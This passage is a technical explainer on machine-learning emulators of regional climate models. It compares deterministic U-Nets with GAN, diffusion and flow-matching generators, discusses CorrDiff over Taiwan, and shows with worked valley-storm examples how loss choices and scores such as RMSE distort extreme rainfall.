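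The network, a U-Net, receives 19 coarse maps per day, each covering 16 by 16 global-model cells. They show temperature, humidity, wind and the height of pressure surfaces at three levels of the atmosphere, plus surface wind, sea-level pressure and aerosols. Doury and colleagues smoothed each map over 3 by 3 cells, because global models simulate weather reliably only at scales several times their grid spacing. The network also receives 43 single numbers, including the greenhouse-gas concentration and the time of year.

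The training simulation runs from 1950 to 2100 with high emissions after 2005. Doury and colleagues chose high emissions so that the network would see the widest range of climates. They then tested it on a simulation with moderate emissions for 2006–2100, which it had not seen. With coarse inputs made from ALADIN's own output, the results were:

| Measure | Emulator | Simple interpolation |
|---|---|---|
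| Root-mean-square error of daily temperature | 0.83 °C | 2.10 °C |
| Day-to-day variance, relative to ALADIN | 95% | 92% |
| Error in mean temperature, 2080–2100 | −0.04 °C | +0.50 °C |

The emulator was less accurate in the hottest weather than it was on average. Its 99th percentile of temperature for 2080–2100 was 0.6 °C too low on average, and it produced only 45% as many days above 30 °C as ALADIN did. A small error in the highest temperatures can cause a large error in the number of days above a fixed threshold.

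Training took about two hours on one graphics card, and downscaling a new simulation took less than a minute once the inputs were ready, whereas ALADIN needs several weeks on a supercomputer. Doury and colleagues trained 31 versions to see how much the random starting weights affected the results. The daily error stayed between 0.80 and 0.86 °C.

### Perfect and imperfect predictors

In real use, the inputs come from a global model, but a modeller can train an emulator on either of two kinds of input:

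**Perfect training:** regional simulation averaged to about 150 km → network → the same regional simulation at 12 km

**Imperfect training:** global model at about 150 km → network → regional simulation at 12 km

The two inputs differ because the global model controls the regional one mainly at the edges of its area. Inside that area, the regional model develops its own weather, so a front may reach Toulouse on Tuesday in one model and on Wednesday in the other. Doury and colleagues compared daily maps of temperature about 3 km up in ALADIN and CNRM-CM5. The correlation averaged 0.9 but fell below 0.75 on one day in ten.

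Let G be the global model's large-scale state, R the regional model's, and d the difference between them:

R = G + d, and local map = F(R)

In perfect training, the network learns F, which maps the regional model's large scales to its local detail. When the network later receives G, it computes F(G) and leaves out d. In imperfect training, the network has to learn to map G directly to F(G + d). It can learn the average of d, which is a steady bias, but not the part that varies randomly from day to day.

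Both effects appear in tests. When Doury and colleagues gave their perfectly trained emulator raw CNRM-CM5 fields, its output was 0.96 °C warmer than ALADIN's for 2006–2025, at least partly because CNRM-CM5 is warmer. *Deep Learning Regional Climate Model Emulators*, by Van der Meer, de Roda Husman and Lhermitte, reports a similar problem in Antarctica. Their emulator of surface mass balance, the net gain or loss of snow and ice, was accurate with inputs from the regional model but gave values that were too low with inputs from the global one.

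Baño-Medina and colleagues compared the two kinds of training for temperature around the Alps, again with ALADIN as the target. They trained each network on years before 2006 and after 2089 and tested it on 2041–2050. With the global model NorESM, the perfectly trained network had an error of about 1 °C, against 2 to 3 °C for the other. That comparison favors perfect training, because each network received the kind of input it had trained on. When given NorESM's own fields, the perfectly trained network had slightly larger daily errors than the other network. After the monthly means of those fields were adjusted to match the regional model's, the perfectly trained network had smaller biases than the other.

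Baño-Medina and colleagues still prefer perfect training, based on saliency maps, which estimate how much each input cell contributes to a prediction. After perfect training, the important cells lay around the target location, whichever global model had driven the simulation. After imperfect training, they were often scattered or misplaced and changed with the global model. Earlier studies that recommended imperfect training had relied on ordinary error scores. For new scenarios from the same global model, perfect training with adjusted inputs looks like the better choice, but the adjustment requires a regional run driven by that model. Neither kind of training transferred reliably to other global models.

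It is also debatable whether an emulator should reproduce d. Doury and colleagues point out that the regional model may differ from the global one for a good reason, such as representing mountains better, or for a bad one, such as inconsistent aerosols. If the reason is bad, an emulator that leaves d out may be more trustworthy than the simulation used to judge it.

Local rain remains partly undetermined even with perfect predictors, as *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) notes.

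### Which inputs to give the network

A useful predictor has to influence the local weather, respond to warming and be simulated well by global models. Temperature, humidity and wind a few kilometres up meet these conditions better than the global model's rainfall, which is often unrealistic. Humidity measures how much water is available, wind determines which slopes the moist air will hit, and temperature affects how much vapour the air can hold and how easily it rises.

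The benchmark therefore uses 15 coarse fields: temperature, humidity, two wind components and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure surface), each at 850, 700 and 500 hPa, or roughly 1.5, 3 and 5.5 km up. Baño-Medina and colleagues found that surface temperature correlated most strongly with temperature higher in the atmosphere. Its correlations with wind were weaker and changed with the season, because westerlies bring mild ocean air to Europe in winter and cool air in summer. When Doury and colleagues kept only the 700 hPa maps, the error rose from 0.83 to 1.1 °C, which was still about half the error from interpolation.

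Plain super-resolution uses only coarse-resolution rainfall as input. Rampal and colleagues give this as one reason climate researchers have made limited use of it.

Coarse rainfall can still be useful alongside other inputs. Glawion, Polz and colleagues (*Beyond Resolution*, 2026) use it as one of 11 input fields for an hourly emulator over Europe. Their global simulation was a favourable case, because its large-scale winds were steered towards those of a reanalysis.

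### Normalisation and elevation

Raw inputs have very different sizes. Specific humidity may be 0.005 kg/kg while geopotential is 55,000 m²/s², so modellers usually rescale each field:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the training period. The same μ and σ must apply to future data. Suppose the training mean is 280 K and σ is 8 K. A future day at 292 K becomes 1.5. If someone instead used a future mean of 284 K, it would become 1.0, and 4 K of warming would vanish before the network saw it. Doury and colleagues rescaled each map by its own daily mean and standard deviation, which removes the warming on purpose, and then supplied those statistics separately among the 43 numbers.

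Rainfall needs different treatment because most values are near zero and a few are huge. Glawion and colleagues used:

p′ = log(p + 0.01) − log(0.01)

with p in mm per hour, before a final rescaling. This turns 1 mm into 4.6 and 100 mm into 9.2. The drawback is that predicting 80 mm instead of 100 mm then costs almost the same as predicting 0.8 mm instead of 1 mm, although only the larger error matters for a flood.

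A network trained for one fixed region can learn where the mountains are from the target maps alone, without a fine elevation map as an extra input. Doury and colleagues' network received no elevation data but reproduced the effect of altitude on mean temperature. In CORDEX-ML-Bench, most groups submitted versions with and without elevation, and both kinds were among the leading entries.

### Separate days or a continuous simulation

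Most emulators are static, meaning they turn the coarse state at one time into a local map for the same time. They can process all the days in parallel, and an error on one day can't affect the next. However, nothing ensures that consecutive maps are consistent with each other.

This matters most for hourly rain. If a storm drops 10 mm an hour on one cell for six hours, that cell gets 60 mm. If a generative network instead places each hour's rain at random in one of three cells, every hourly map looks realistic, but the wettest cell gets only 32 mm on average. When Glawion and colleagues' network generated each hour independently, it matched hourly rainfall intensities well but underestimated daily maxima by up to a factor of two. Generating each hour independently made almost no difference for temperature.

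One remedy is to give the network its own map from the previous hour. When Glawion and colleagues trained a network with the true map from the previous hour and then ran it on its own output, errors grew until six-month rainfall exceeded a million millimetres in places. They suspect that the network had learned to copy the previous map and make little use of the global model's data. Adding random amounts of noise to the previous map during training fixed this by keeping the network from depending on that map completely. The retrained network ran for six months without deteriorating and closely matched the regional model's daily maxima, although its ensemble spread was too small. The test covered only the present climate.

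Sha, Hertneky and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Regional Emulation for Kilometer-Scale Dynamical Downscaling*, go further and step the atmosphere itself forward, much as a regional model does:

state(t + 1 hour) = N(state(t), coarse fields)

N is the network, and the state contains wind, temperature, moisture and pressure on a 4 km grid at 12 levels, and several surface variables. The coarse fields keep the simulation close to the driving model. Sha and colleagues trained N on a 1980–2018 simulation of the southern and south-eastern United States, driven by a reanalysis. N then ran for four years, more than 35,000 steps, without drifting. A separate network calculated rainfall from the state and produced too few areas of rain, especially in summer.

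The emulator also stayed stable through two 30-year periods of a global climate simulation. It warmed by 3.04 °C between the two periods, while the global model warmed by 3.79 °C. A regional model can correctly warm less than the global model driving it, but Sha and colleagues had no physics-based regional run to compare with, and they had trained their network only on the recent climate. An emulator that steps forward in time can also lack some kinds of memory. This one calculates soil moisture afterwards as an output and doesn't carry it forward to the next step, so dry soil in June can't make July hotter.

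## Choosing the network: one best map or many plausible ones

Coarse inputs don't fully determine local weather, so a modeller has to choose between two kinds of model. A deterministic model returns one map for each coarse input, its best estimate for that day, while a generative model returns a different plausible map each time it runs. The choice matters much more for heavy rain than for temperature, and it can change the running time more than a hundredfold.

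### From coarse fields to a fine map

Most deterministic models for downscaling are U-Nets, and most generative models have a U-Net inside them. The network that Sagna and colleagues built for West African rainfall is typical. It starts from 18 reanalysis maps for one day and two fixed maps, which show land elevation and the fraction of each cell that is land. It then works in five steps:

1. Interpolate the weather maps from 0.25° to the 0.1° grid of the target, which has 192 by 352 cells, and stack all 20 maps.
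2. Slide small 3 by 3 grids of weights across the stack. Each set of weights produces one new map, called a channel, and this step produces 64 of them.
3. Halve the height and width of the maps and apply new weights, four times over. This leaves 12 by 22 cells with 1,024 channels.
4. Double the size again in four stages. At each stage, add the channels of the same size from the shrinking half, through links called skip connections, and apply more weights.
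5. Combine the remaining channels into one number per cell and set negative values to zero. The result is the day's rainfall in millimetres.

Shrinking the grid lets the network combine information from distant places. On the full grid, a 3 by 3 window spans about 33 km. On the smallest grid, each cell is 1.6° wide, so the same window spans more than 500 km, enough to take in a large storm system and its surroundings. Shrinking also blurs the exact positions of coasts and ridges, which the skip connections restore.

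This design varies between studies. For eastern Canada, Alipourhajiagha, Lemaire and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic U-Net Approach to Downscaling Climate Simulations*, enlarge an 8 by 8 input to 128 by 128 cells and train the network to predict only the difference between this crude map and the true one. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that predicting such a difference made training faster and the results more accurate. Doury and colleagues' network for France instead starts on the coarse grid and has extra doubling stages.

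A larger network does not necessarily perform better. Sagna and colleagues' U-Net has 29 million weights. For rainfall over France, *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* reports slightly better results after cutting a similar network from about 28 million weights to 390,000. Sagna and colleagues also tried attention modules, extra layers that learn which channels and places to emphasise, but dropped them because they slightly lowered validation scores.

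### Why the best single map is too smooth

Suppose that on a certain kind of day a storm drops 80 mm of rain on valley A or on valley B, with equal chance, and that the coarse fields look the same in both cases. If the network predicts *a* mm for valley A, its expected squared error there is:

½(80 − a)² + ½a²

This is smallest at a = 40, where it equals 1,600. Predicting 80 mm would double it to 3,200. The same holds for valley B, so a network trained on squared error predicts 40 mm in both valleys, an outcome that never occurs. The total of 80 mm is right, but the prediction no longer contains the extreme of 80 mm in a single valley. A flood model that responds only to more than 60 mm would never produce a flood from these predictions.

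The general rule is:

E[(y − a)² | X] = Var(y | X) + (E[y | X] − a)²

Here X is the coarse state and y is the local rainfall. No prediction can reduce the first term, so the best choice of *a* is the conditional mean E[y | X], the average local rainfall over all days with that coarse state. More data or a bigger network would bring the prediction closer to this mean, so only better inputs or a different training goal could restore the 80 mm.

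Absolute error can do worse, because it is smallest at the median. If the storm were equally likely to hit any of three valleys, each valley would stay dry on two such days out of three. A network trained on squared error would predict 26.7 mm in each valley, and one trained on absolute error would predict no rain in any of them.

This smoothing affects temperature much less. Altitude and the large-scale air mass determine most of the local temperature, so the possible maps for one coarse state differ little and their average still looks like a map of a real day. In CORDEX-ML-Bench, Rampal and colleagues found that deterministic models remained competitive with generative ones for temperature but generally fell behind them for rainfall.

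The choice of when to stop training can also cause smoothing. Modellers save the network at intervals and usually keep the version with the lowest error on validation data. Esquivel-González, González and colleagues (2026) tested this for the Canary Islands in *Assessing Diffusion and Rectified Flow Models for Multivariate Statistical Climate Downscaling*. Choosing by root-mean-square error alone could favour versions with smaller average errors but worse extremes. A combined score that included errors in the extreme percentiles balanced the two better, in both generative and deterministic models.

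### An asymmetric loss

One repair is to make underestimates of heavy rain more expensive. Sagna and colleagues used a loss that Doury and colleagues had proposed for this purpose:

L = average of [ |y − ŷ| + G(y)² · max(0, y − ŷ) ]

Here y is the true rainfall, ŷ is the prediction, and G(y) is the rank of the true amount among wet days at that location, from 0 to 1. Suppose the true amount is 80 mm, the local 99th percentile, so G² is 0.98. Predicting 70 mm then gives a loss of 10 + 9.8 = 19.8, while predicting 90 mm gives a loss of only 10. If the true amount is the local median, G² is 0.25, and an underestimate of 10 mm gives a loss of 12.5.

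Let p be the chance that the storm hits a given valley. With this loss, raising the prediction there by 1 mm reduces the loss by about 2 units if the storm comes and adds 1 unit if it doesn't, so it lowers the expected loss when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. With two valleys, p is 1/2, so the network predicts 80 mm in both. This recovers the extreme, but the total is 160 mm, twice the true amount. With four valleys, p is 1/4, so the network predicts no rain in any of them.

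Results from two regions are consistent with this arithmetic. In the French test, the 99th percentile of wet-day rainfall from an asymmetric-loss U-Net was no more than about 13% too low at 95% of grid points, but the network overestimated average rainfall across the whole area on the wettest days. In West Africa, where large-scale fields may contain little information about exactly where storms occur, the network trained with this loss greatly underestimated extreme rainfall. Sagna and colleagues point out that the absolute-error term still pulls predictions towards the median.

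### Predicting a distribution for each cell

A network can also describe the uncertainty instead of choosing one value. For daily rainfall, a common choice is the Bernoulli-Gamma distribution. The network outputs three numbers for each cell: the chance of rain p, and the shape α and scale β of a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for the amount on wet days:

P(y = 0) = 1 − p

f(y) = p · y^(α−1) · e^(−y/β) / (β^α · Γ(α)), for y > 0

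Γ is the gamma function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to what happened. This is −log(1 − p) on a dry day and −log f(y) on a wet day. The loss is therefore low when the network assigned a high probability to the true amount, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero.

For valley A, the network might output p = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 40 mm. The mean is p · α · β = 40 mm, the same as before. But the distribution also gives the chance of more than 80 mm:

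P(y > 80) = 0.5 · e^(−2) · (1 + 2) = 0.20

This is useful for anyone who needs to know the risk at one site. The benefit disappears if the modeller publishes only the mean, as some groups in CORDEX-ML-Bench did when they entered such networks as deterministic models.

Drawing maps from these distributions creates another problem, because the network gives the odds for each cell but no information about how the cells vary together. If a program draws the two valleys independently, both flood on 25% of such days and both stay dry on another 25%, though in reality exactly one floods every time. On a full grid, independent draws produce a speckled pattern of wet and dry cells. In the French test, maps drawn this way were fragmented and underestimated heavy rainfall averaged over the area, although the same network gave realistic statistics at single grid points.

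Averaging over a catchment makes the error worse for rivers. Suppose a catchment has 100 cells, and a storm is equally likely to drop 80 mm on all of them or miss them all. Drawing each cell's rainfall independently would put rain in about half the cells each time, so the catchment average would stay close to 40 mm and almost never reach the 80 mm that causes the flood.

### Adversarial networks and other one-pass generators

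A generative model produces the whole map at once. It takes the coarse state X and random numbers z and returns a map G(X, z). For the two valleys, one draw of z should give 80 mm in A and nothing in B, and another should give the reverse. The average over many draws is then 40 mm in each valley, although no single map shows 40 mm in both.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns this through competition between two networks. The generator makes maps, and a critic scores how real a map looks for the given coarse state. In the Wasserstein version, which Sagna and colleagues used, the training goal is:

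min over G, max over C: E[C(Y, X)] − E[C(G(X, z), X)]

The critic C is trained to score true maps Y higher than generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce maps that the critic scores higher. A penalty keeps the critic's score from changing too steeply. The critic can easily learn to give a low score to a map with 40 mm in both valleys, because no true map looks like that.

Sagna and colleagues kept their trained U-Net fixed and used a smaller generator, with 7.2 million weights, to add a random correction to its map. They combined the critic's score with a squared error and a match between the largest rainfall in each generated map and in the true one. They applied the squared error to the average of eight generated maps, which divides its penalty on differences between the maps by eight. Applying it to each map separately would push the generator back towards a single answer.

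GANs are fast but hard to train. Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*, list their problems as unstable training, poor performance on rare extremes, and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the possible maps. With mode collapse, the generator might always place the storm over valley A, even though each map would still look realistic.

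A one-pass generator can be trained without a critic. Alipourhajiagha and colleagues add 16 random numbers near the end of a U-Net and train it on a version of the ensemble score CRPS. Of the four losses they tried, this loss gave the most realistic fine-scale rainfall variability, though it overestimated extremes. A squared error with extra weight on heavy rain had the lowest mean absolute error for rainfall, 1.19 mm a day against 1.35 mm, but substantially underestimated heavy rain. EnScale, another one-pass generator, is also trained on an ensemble score.

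### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to true fine maps and teach a network to remove it. The noisy version of a map is:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the true map in standardised units, and ε is a map of random numbers from a bell curve. As the step number t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so almost nothing of the original map remains at the last step. At ᾱ_t = 0.64, a value of 2 becomes 1.6 + 0.6ε.

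For each training example, the computer picks a random step, adds the right amount of noise, and gives the network the noisy map, the step number and the coarse fields for that day. The network estimates the noise, with the loss:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, X)‖²

Supplying the coarse fields X is called conditioning, and it ties the result to that day's weather. Most designs interpolate these fields to the fine grid and stack them with the noisy map as extra channels. To generate a map, the computer starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until the map is clean. The standard method also adds a little fresh noise at each step.

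The loss is again a squared error, so it may seem odd that the maps don't come out smooth. The reason is that the network now averages only over maps that fit the noisy one in front of it. Let d be +1 if the storm hits valley A and −1 if it hits valley B. If the noisy value of d is x, the best estimate of d is:

tanh( √ᾱ_t · x / (1 − ᾱ_t) )

Early in the process, with ᾱ_t = 0.01 and x = 0.5, the estimate is 0.05, or 42 mm in A and 38 mm in B, which is almost the smooth average. Later, with ᾱ_t = 0.8 and x = 0.9, the estimate is 0.999, or 80 mm in A and almost nothing in B. The random noise gradually moves the map towards a storm in one valley, and over many runs each valley gets the storm about half the time.

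Diffusion is slow because it takes many steps, and one way to speed it up is to work on compressed maps. For the Canary Islands, Esquivel-González and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a map and rebuild it. It reduced three variables on a 72 by 192 grid (41,472 numbers) to four channels on a 9 by 24 grid (864 numbers). The rebuilt maps had typical errors of about 0.15 °C for maximum temperature and 0.3 mm for rainfall. The diffusion model then needed only 100 steps on the compressed version. It cannot recover detail that the autoencoder loses, so the rebuilt maps should be tested separately.

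### Flow matching

Flow matching also turns noise into a map, but along a simpler path. Training connects a noise map x₀ to a true map x₁ by a straight line (x₀ now stands for the noise):

x_t = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀, for t from 0 to 1

The network learns the velocity along this line, x₁ − x₀, from the current point, the time t and the coarse fields. If the noise value is −0.5 and the true value 1.5, the velocity is 2 and the halfway point is 0.5. To generate a map, the computer starts from noise and moves it in small steps:

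x_(t+Δt) = x_t + Δt · v_θ(x_t, t, X)

The straight lines that join different pairs of noise and map cross each other, and at a crossing the network learns the average of their velocities. The paths it produces therefore curve, and the computer needs several steps to follow them, whereas straight paths would need only one. This is still usually far fewer steps than standard diffusion needs.

Tests of flow matching's quality have given mixed results. In the Canary Islands, Esquivel-González and colleagues compared diffusion with rectified flow, a form of flow matching, using the same network design. Rectified flow's average errors were competitive, but it underestimated rainfall variability and extremes more than diffusion did. For rainfall around Singapore, refined from 8 km to 2 km, *Flow Matching for Convective-Scale Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) found flow matching competitive with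 a leading diffusion model and particularly good at spatial structure. Speed is still the main reason to choose flow matching, and its extremes need checking in each new region.

### CorrDiff over Taiwan

CorrDiff, the model that Mardani and colleagues at NVIDIA developed with Taiwan's weather service, combines a deterministic U-Net with a diffusion model. The researchers had first tried diffusion alone, but training was slow and the maps had incoherent structures. They therefore split the fine map x into two parts, given the coarse state y:

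x = μ + r, where μ = E[x | y]

A U-Net trained on squared error estimates the mean μ, and a diffusion model generates the remainder r. In each of the two valleys, μ is 40 mm. The remainder is either +40 mm in A and −40 mm in B, or the reverse, so μ + r is 80 mm in one valley and zero in the other.

The advantage is that r varies less than x. If the U-Net has learned the mean correctly, then:

Var(r) = E[Var(x | y)] ≤ Var(x)

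The U-Net predicts what the coarse state determines, such as the cooling effect of altitude, and leaves mainly small-scale differences to the diffusion model. The diffusion model also receives the U-Net's map, μ, as an input. To produce one result, it starts with noise and removes it over 18 steps, leaving a remainder that is added to μ.

The input was the ERA5 reanalysis at 25 km, on a grid of 36 by 36 cells. Its 12 fields covered temperature, wind and pressure-level height at two altitudes, temperature and wind near the ground, and the total water vapour in the air column. The target, on a grid of 448 by 448 cells, came from the weather service's 2 km WRF simulations, which take in radar observations. Its four fields were temperature, two wind components and radar reflectivity, which is the strength of the radar echo from raindrops. The input had no rainfall or radar field, so the model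 had to create the rain pattern from the other variables.

Mardani and colleagues trained on about 24,000 hourly maps from 2018–2020 and tested on 205 random times in 2021, generating 32 maps for each. The table gives the CRPS for CorrDiff's ensemble and, for everything else, the mean absolute error, which is the equivalent of the CRPS for a single map.

| Method | Radar reflectivity (dBZ) | Temperature (°C) | Eastward wind (m/s) | Northward wind (m/s) |
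|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff, ensemble (CRPS) | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| CorrDiff, average of the ensemble | 2.54 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| U-Net alone | 2.51 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Random forest | 3.56 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Interpolated ERA5 | – | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

CorrDiff's CRPS is 14% to 24% lower than the U-Net's error. As with R2-D2, much of that gap can come from comparing an ensemble with a single map. The average of CorrDiff's maps is almost exactly as accurate as the U-Net's map, so the diffusion step adds little to the best guess. It is useful because it adds realistic detail and shows the range of possible outcomes.

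The detail that diffusion adds matters most for rain. The U-Net had lost variability in the radar field at all scales. Diffusion restored it, although it left somewhat too much at 10–50 km and too little above 100 km. For wind, diffusion restored variability at 10–200 km but hardly changed the overall distribution of wind speeds. For temperature, the improvement was small.

### A cold front and two typhoons

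A model can score well on average and still produce incoherent maps, so Mardani and colleagues also examined individual storms. In a cold front on 13 February 2022, CorrDiff sharpened the contrasts in temperature and wind at the front, though less than in the WRF target. It placed the strongest radar echoes along the same line, so the temperature, wind and radar fields were consistent with each other. The amount of sharpening varied across other fronts.

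Typhoons were harder. The three years of training data included only 22 hourly maps with a typhoon, from five storms. These are the results for Typhoon Haikui on 3 September 2023, with winds averaged in circles around the centre:

| | ERA5 | CorrDiff | WRF target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest average wind | 22 m/s | 33 m/s | 45 m/s |
| Distance of that wind from the centre | 75 km | about 50 km | 25 km |

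CorrDiff corrected about half of the error in both strength and size. Most of this correction came from the U-Net. The diffusion step added the most extreme local winds, which reached 40 m/s, compared with 50 m/s in WRF.

For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, CorrDiff failed to recover the storm's strength at most of the times examined, because its coarse input, ERA5, misrepresented the storm itself and adding detail could not correct that. WRF simulated a small storm that stayed over the sea, but the storm in ERA5 was so wide that Taiwan's mountains weakened it. The storm's winds in ERA5 were at times less than a third as strong as in WRF.

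The researchers then applied CorrDiff to 648 typhoon cases from 1980–2020 and compared the results with Japanese storm records. It removed most of ERA5's error in wind speed for storms up to 50 m/s, and made winds above 33 m/s five times as frequent. But it shrank every storm, even those that were already the right size or too small. It seems to have learned a correction for typhoons that are too wide in ERA5, and to apply it to all of them.

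### An ensemble that is too confident

CorrDiff's 32 maps also differ too little from one another. For most variables, their spread was smaller than the error of their average, and the true value often fell outside their range. Researchers call such an ensemble under-dispersed, and a planner who used it would underestimate the chance of values far from the average.

*Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) traces part of this problem to the two-step design. The U-Net fits its training days better than it fits new days, so the remainders that the diffusion model learns from are too small. If they are typically 3 mm in training and 4 mm on new days, a diffusion model that copies the training remainders perfectly will produce a spread that is 25% too small. Computing the remainders on days that the U-Net has not seen should reduce the problem, but this requires more training.

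The two-step design can't be the only cause. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) tested two other diffusion models. Both added realistic variability, but their spread was too small relative to their errors.

CorrDiff has two more limits that matter for climate work. Like most emulators, it is static, so a storm's small-scale detail may jump from hour to hour. Mardani and colleagues also did not test it on future climates, which they name as a further challenge.

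### Whether two steps are better than one

Larsson, Fuentes-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Downscaling with Stochastic Interpolants (CDSI)*, compared four designs with the same U-Net inside and the same number of passes through the training data. The task was to go from a global model at about 110 km to a European regional model at 12 km. Their own method, a stochastic interpolant, is a relative of flow matching that starts from the interpolated coarse map instead of pure noise. These are the results for 2009, with five maps per day for the generative models:

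| Method | Rainfall RMSE (mm) | Rainfall CRPS (mm) | Temperature RMSE (°C) | Temperature CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 3.18 | – | 1.87 | – |
| Diffusion alone | 3.99 | 1.40 | 2.94 | 1.45 |
| CorrDiff | 3.49 | 1.15 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Stochastic interpolant | 3.40 | 1.16 | 2.04 | 0.90 |

The U-Net has the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE), as theory predicts, because it estimates the conditional mean, which minimises squared error. The average of a generative model's maps approaches the same mean as the number of maps grows. Averaging 100 maps instead of five reduced CorrDiff's rainfall error from 3.49 to 3.26 mm.

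Diffusion alone did badly here because it left visible noise in the maps. That agrees with the experience over Taiwan, but it doesn't show that diffusion needs a first step. The leading model in CORDEX-ML-Bench is a one-step diffusion model related to the UK diffusion emulator, and some versions of it trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data, whereas Larsson and colleagues allowed 25. A two-step design, or one that starts from the coarse map, is safer when little training is possible.

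With a two-step model, the modeller has to train two networks and usually keep both in memory. Training CorrDiff over Taiwan took seven days on 128 high-end graphics processors, or about 21,500 processor-hours.

### What each network costs to run

Running time depends mainly on how often the computer must evaluate the network to make one map:

| Model | Network evaluations per map |
|---|---|
| U-Net | 1 |
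| EnScale and other one-pass generators | 1 pass |
| RCMFlow, a flow-matching model in CORDEX-ML-Bench | 25 |
| CorrDiff, as Larsson and colleagues ran it | 40 |
| ParamDiffusion, a two-step diffusion model | about 1,000 |

In CORDEX-ML-Bench, EnScale, the adversarial network ResGAN and most of the deterministic models took less than ten seconds per simulated year. The leading diffusion model took 20 to 40 minutes on one A100, a high-end graphics processor. These times are approximate because the groups used different code and hardware. Rampal and colleagues attribute much of the difference between diffusion and flow matching to the number of network evaluations, since diffusion samplers like the leading model's typically need hundreds or thousands.

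A year of daily maps requires 365,000 network evaluations at 1,000 per map. If those take 30 minutes, the same network would need about 45 seconds at 25 evaluations per map.

The difference in speed matters for large ensembles. Researchers have used ResGAN to downscale more than 15,000 simulated years in under a day on one A100. The slower model, at 30 minutes per simulated year, would take 7,500 hours, or more than ten months, to do the same job. A hundred processors would cut that to about three days, so a group with access to a large computer could still use it. Ten simulations of 100 years each would take about three weeks on one processor.

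One way to speed up generation is to use fewer network evaluations per map. Larsson and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 40, and with CorrDiff more evaluations made the spread worse. Another is distillation, which trains a network to do in very few steps what originally took many. *Climate downscaling with likelihood functional flow matching* (2026) applied this to daily temperatures on a 1 km grid. Its model needed 0.35 seconds per map, compared with about 19 seconds for a reimplementation of CorrDiff, and had a CRPS 5% to 17% lower. The team gave CorrDiff about ten times as much training computation, which makes the comparison fairer, but it built both models itself.

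All of these models are much faster than a regional simulation. CorrDiff makes a map in 0.18 seconds on one graphics processor, while the Taiwanese weather service's WRF model needs about 91 seconds per forecast hour on 928 processor cores. That makes CorrDiff about 500 times faster, although the paper also gives factors of 22 and 652. As in the Australian comparison, the network outputs only four fields.

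For average temperature, a U-Net trained on squared error is usually enough. Someone who needs the risk of heavy rain at separate sites can add a Bernoulli-Gamma output with almost no extra computation. Floods in a river catchment depend on which places get rain at the same time, so estimating them calls for a generative model. An asymmetric-loss U-Net is worth testing on the same data before using diffusion. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* argues that comparisons with a squared-error U-Net may have overstated the value of diffusion, because that U-Net was already known to perform poorly on rainfall.

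## Scoring the maps in today's climate

A test in today's climate compares a network's maps with the true maps for years left out of its training. The result depends heavily on which score is used. The same network can have a low typical daily error but do badly on extreme rainfall, so anyone evaluating a network should ask for several scores and know what each one misses.

### Daily error and the misplaced storm

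The most common score is the root-mean-square error of daily values:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)² ]

Here ŷ is the downscaled value, y is the true one, and the sum runs over all N combinations of day and grid cell. A low RMSE means the maps follow each day's weather closely, but blurring the maps can also lower the RMSE.

The storm that drops 80 mm on one of two valleys, with equal chance, shows why. The blurred prediction of 40 mm in both valleys has a mean squared error of 1,600. A perfectly calibrated generative model puts the storm in each valley half the time, but it can't know which valley is right on a given day. Half of its maps are exactly right, and the other half are wrong by 80 mm in both valleys:

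½ · 0² + ½ · 80² = 3,200

The generative model's score of 3,200 is twice the error of the blurred map, although only the generative model produces storms that could happen. A map with no rain anywhere also scores 3,200, because it is wrong by 80 mm in one valley and right in the other.

The factor of two holds in general. If ŷ is a random draw from the true distribution of y for the coarse state X, then ŷ and y are independent and have the same mean and variance, so:

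E[(ŷ − y)² | X] = Var(ŷ | X) + Var(y | X) = 2 · Var(y | X)

The blurred map, which is the conditional mean, has an error of only Var(y | X). *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), a paper on image restoration, proves the same result for whole images. Weather forecasters call this problem the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that a forecast with a storm in the wrong place is penalized once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one where none occurred.

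Averaging several generated maps before scoring removes most of this penalty. The average of n maps from a perfectly calibrated model has a mean squared error of (1 + 1/n) · Var(y | X), so the RMSE is 41% above the minimum for a single map but only 5% above it for the average of ten. Published figures are hard to compare because papers average at different stages. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* calculates each score separately for 50 generated simulations and then averages the scores, which keeps the full penalty. *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* (2026) averages ten maps before calculating the RMSE, but uses a single map for spatial correlations because averaging smooths the patterns.

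### Wettest days, hottest days and wet-day intensity

Climate statistics avoid the double penalty because they don't depend on getting each day right. Two common ones are Rx1day, the rainfall on the wettest day of the year, and TXx, the temperature on the hottest day. At each grid cell s, the judge finds the highest daily value of each year and averages it over Y years:

M(s) = (1/Y) Σ_years max over days of y(day, s)

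The score is the root-mean-square difference between the network's M and the true M over all cells. Suppose the two valleys have 100 storm days a year. The true Rx1day is 80 mm in both valleys. The generative model also gives 80 mm, but the blurred network gives 40 mm.

To score a generative model, evaluators should find the maximum in each simulation and then average those maxima. Averaging the daily maps first would blur the storms.

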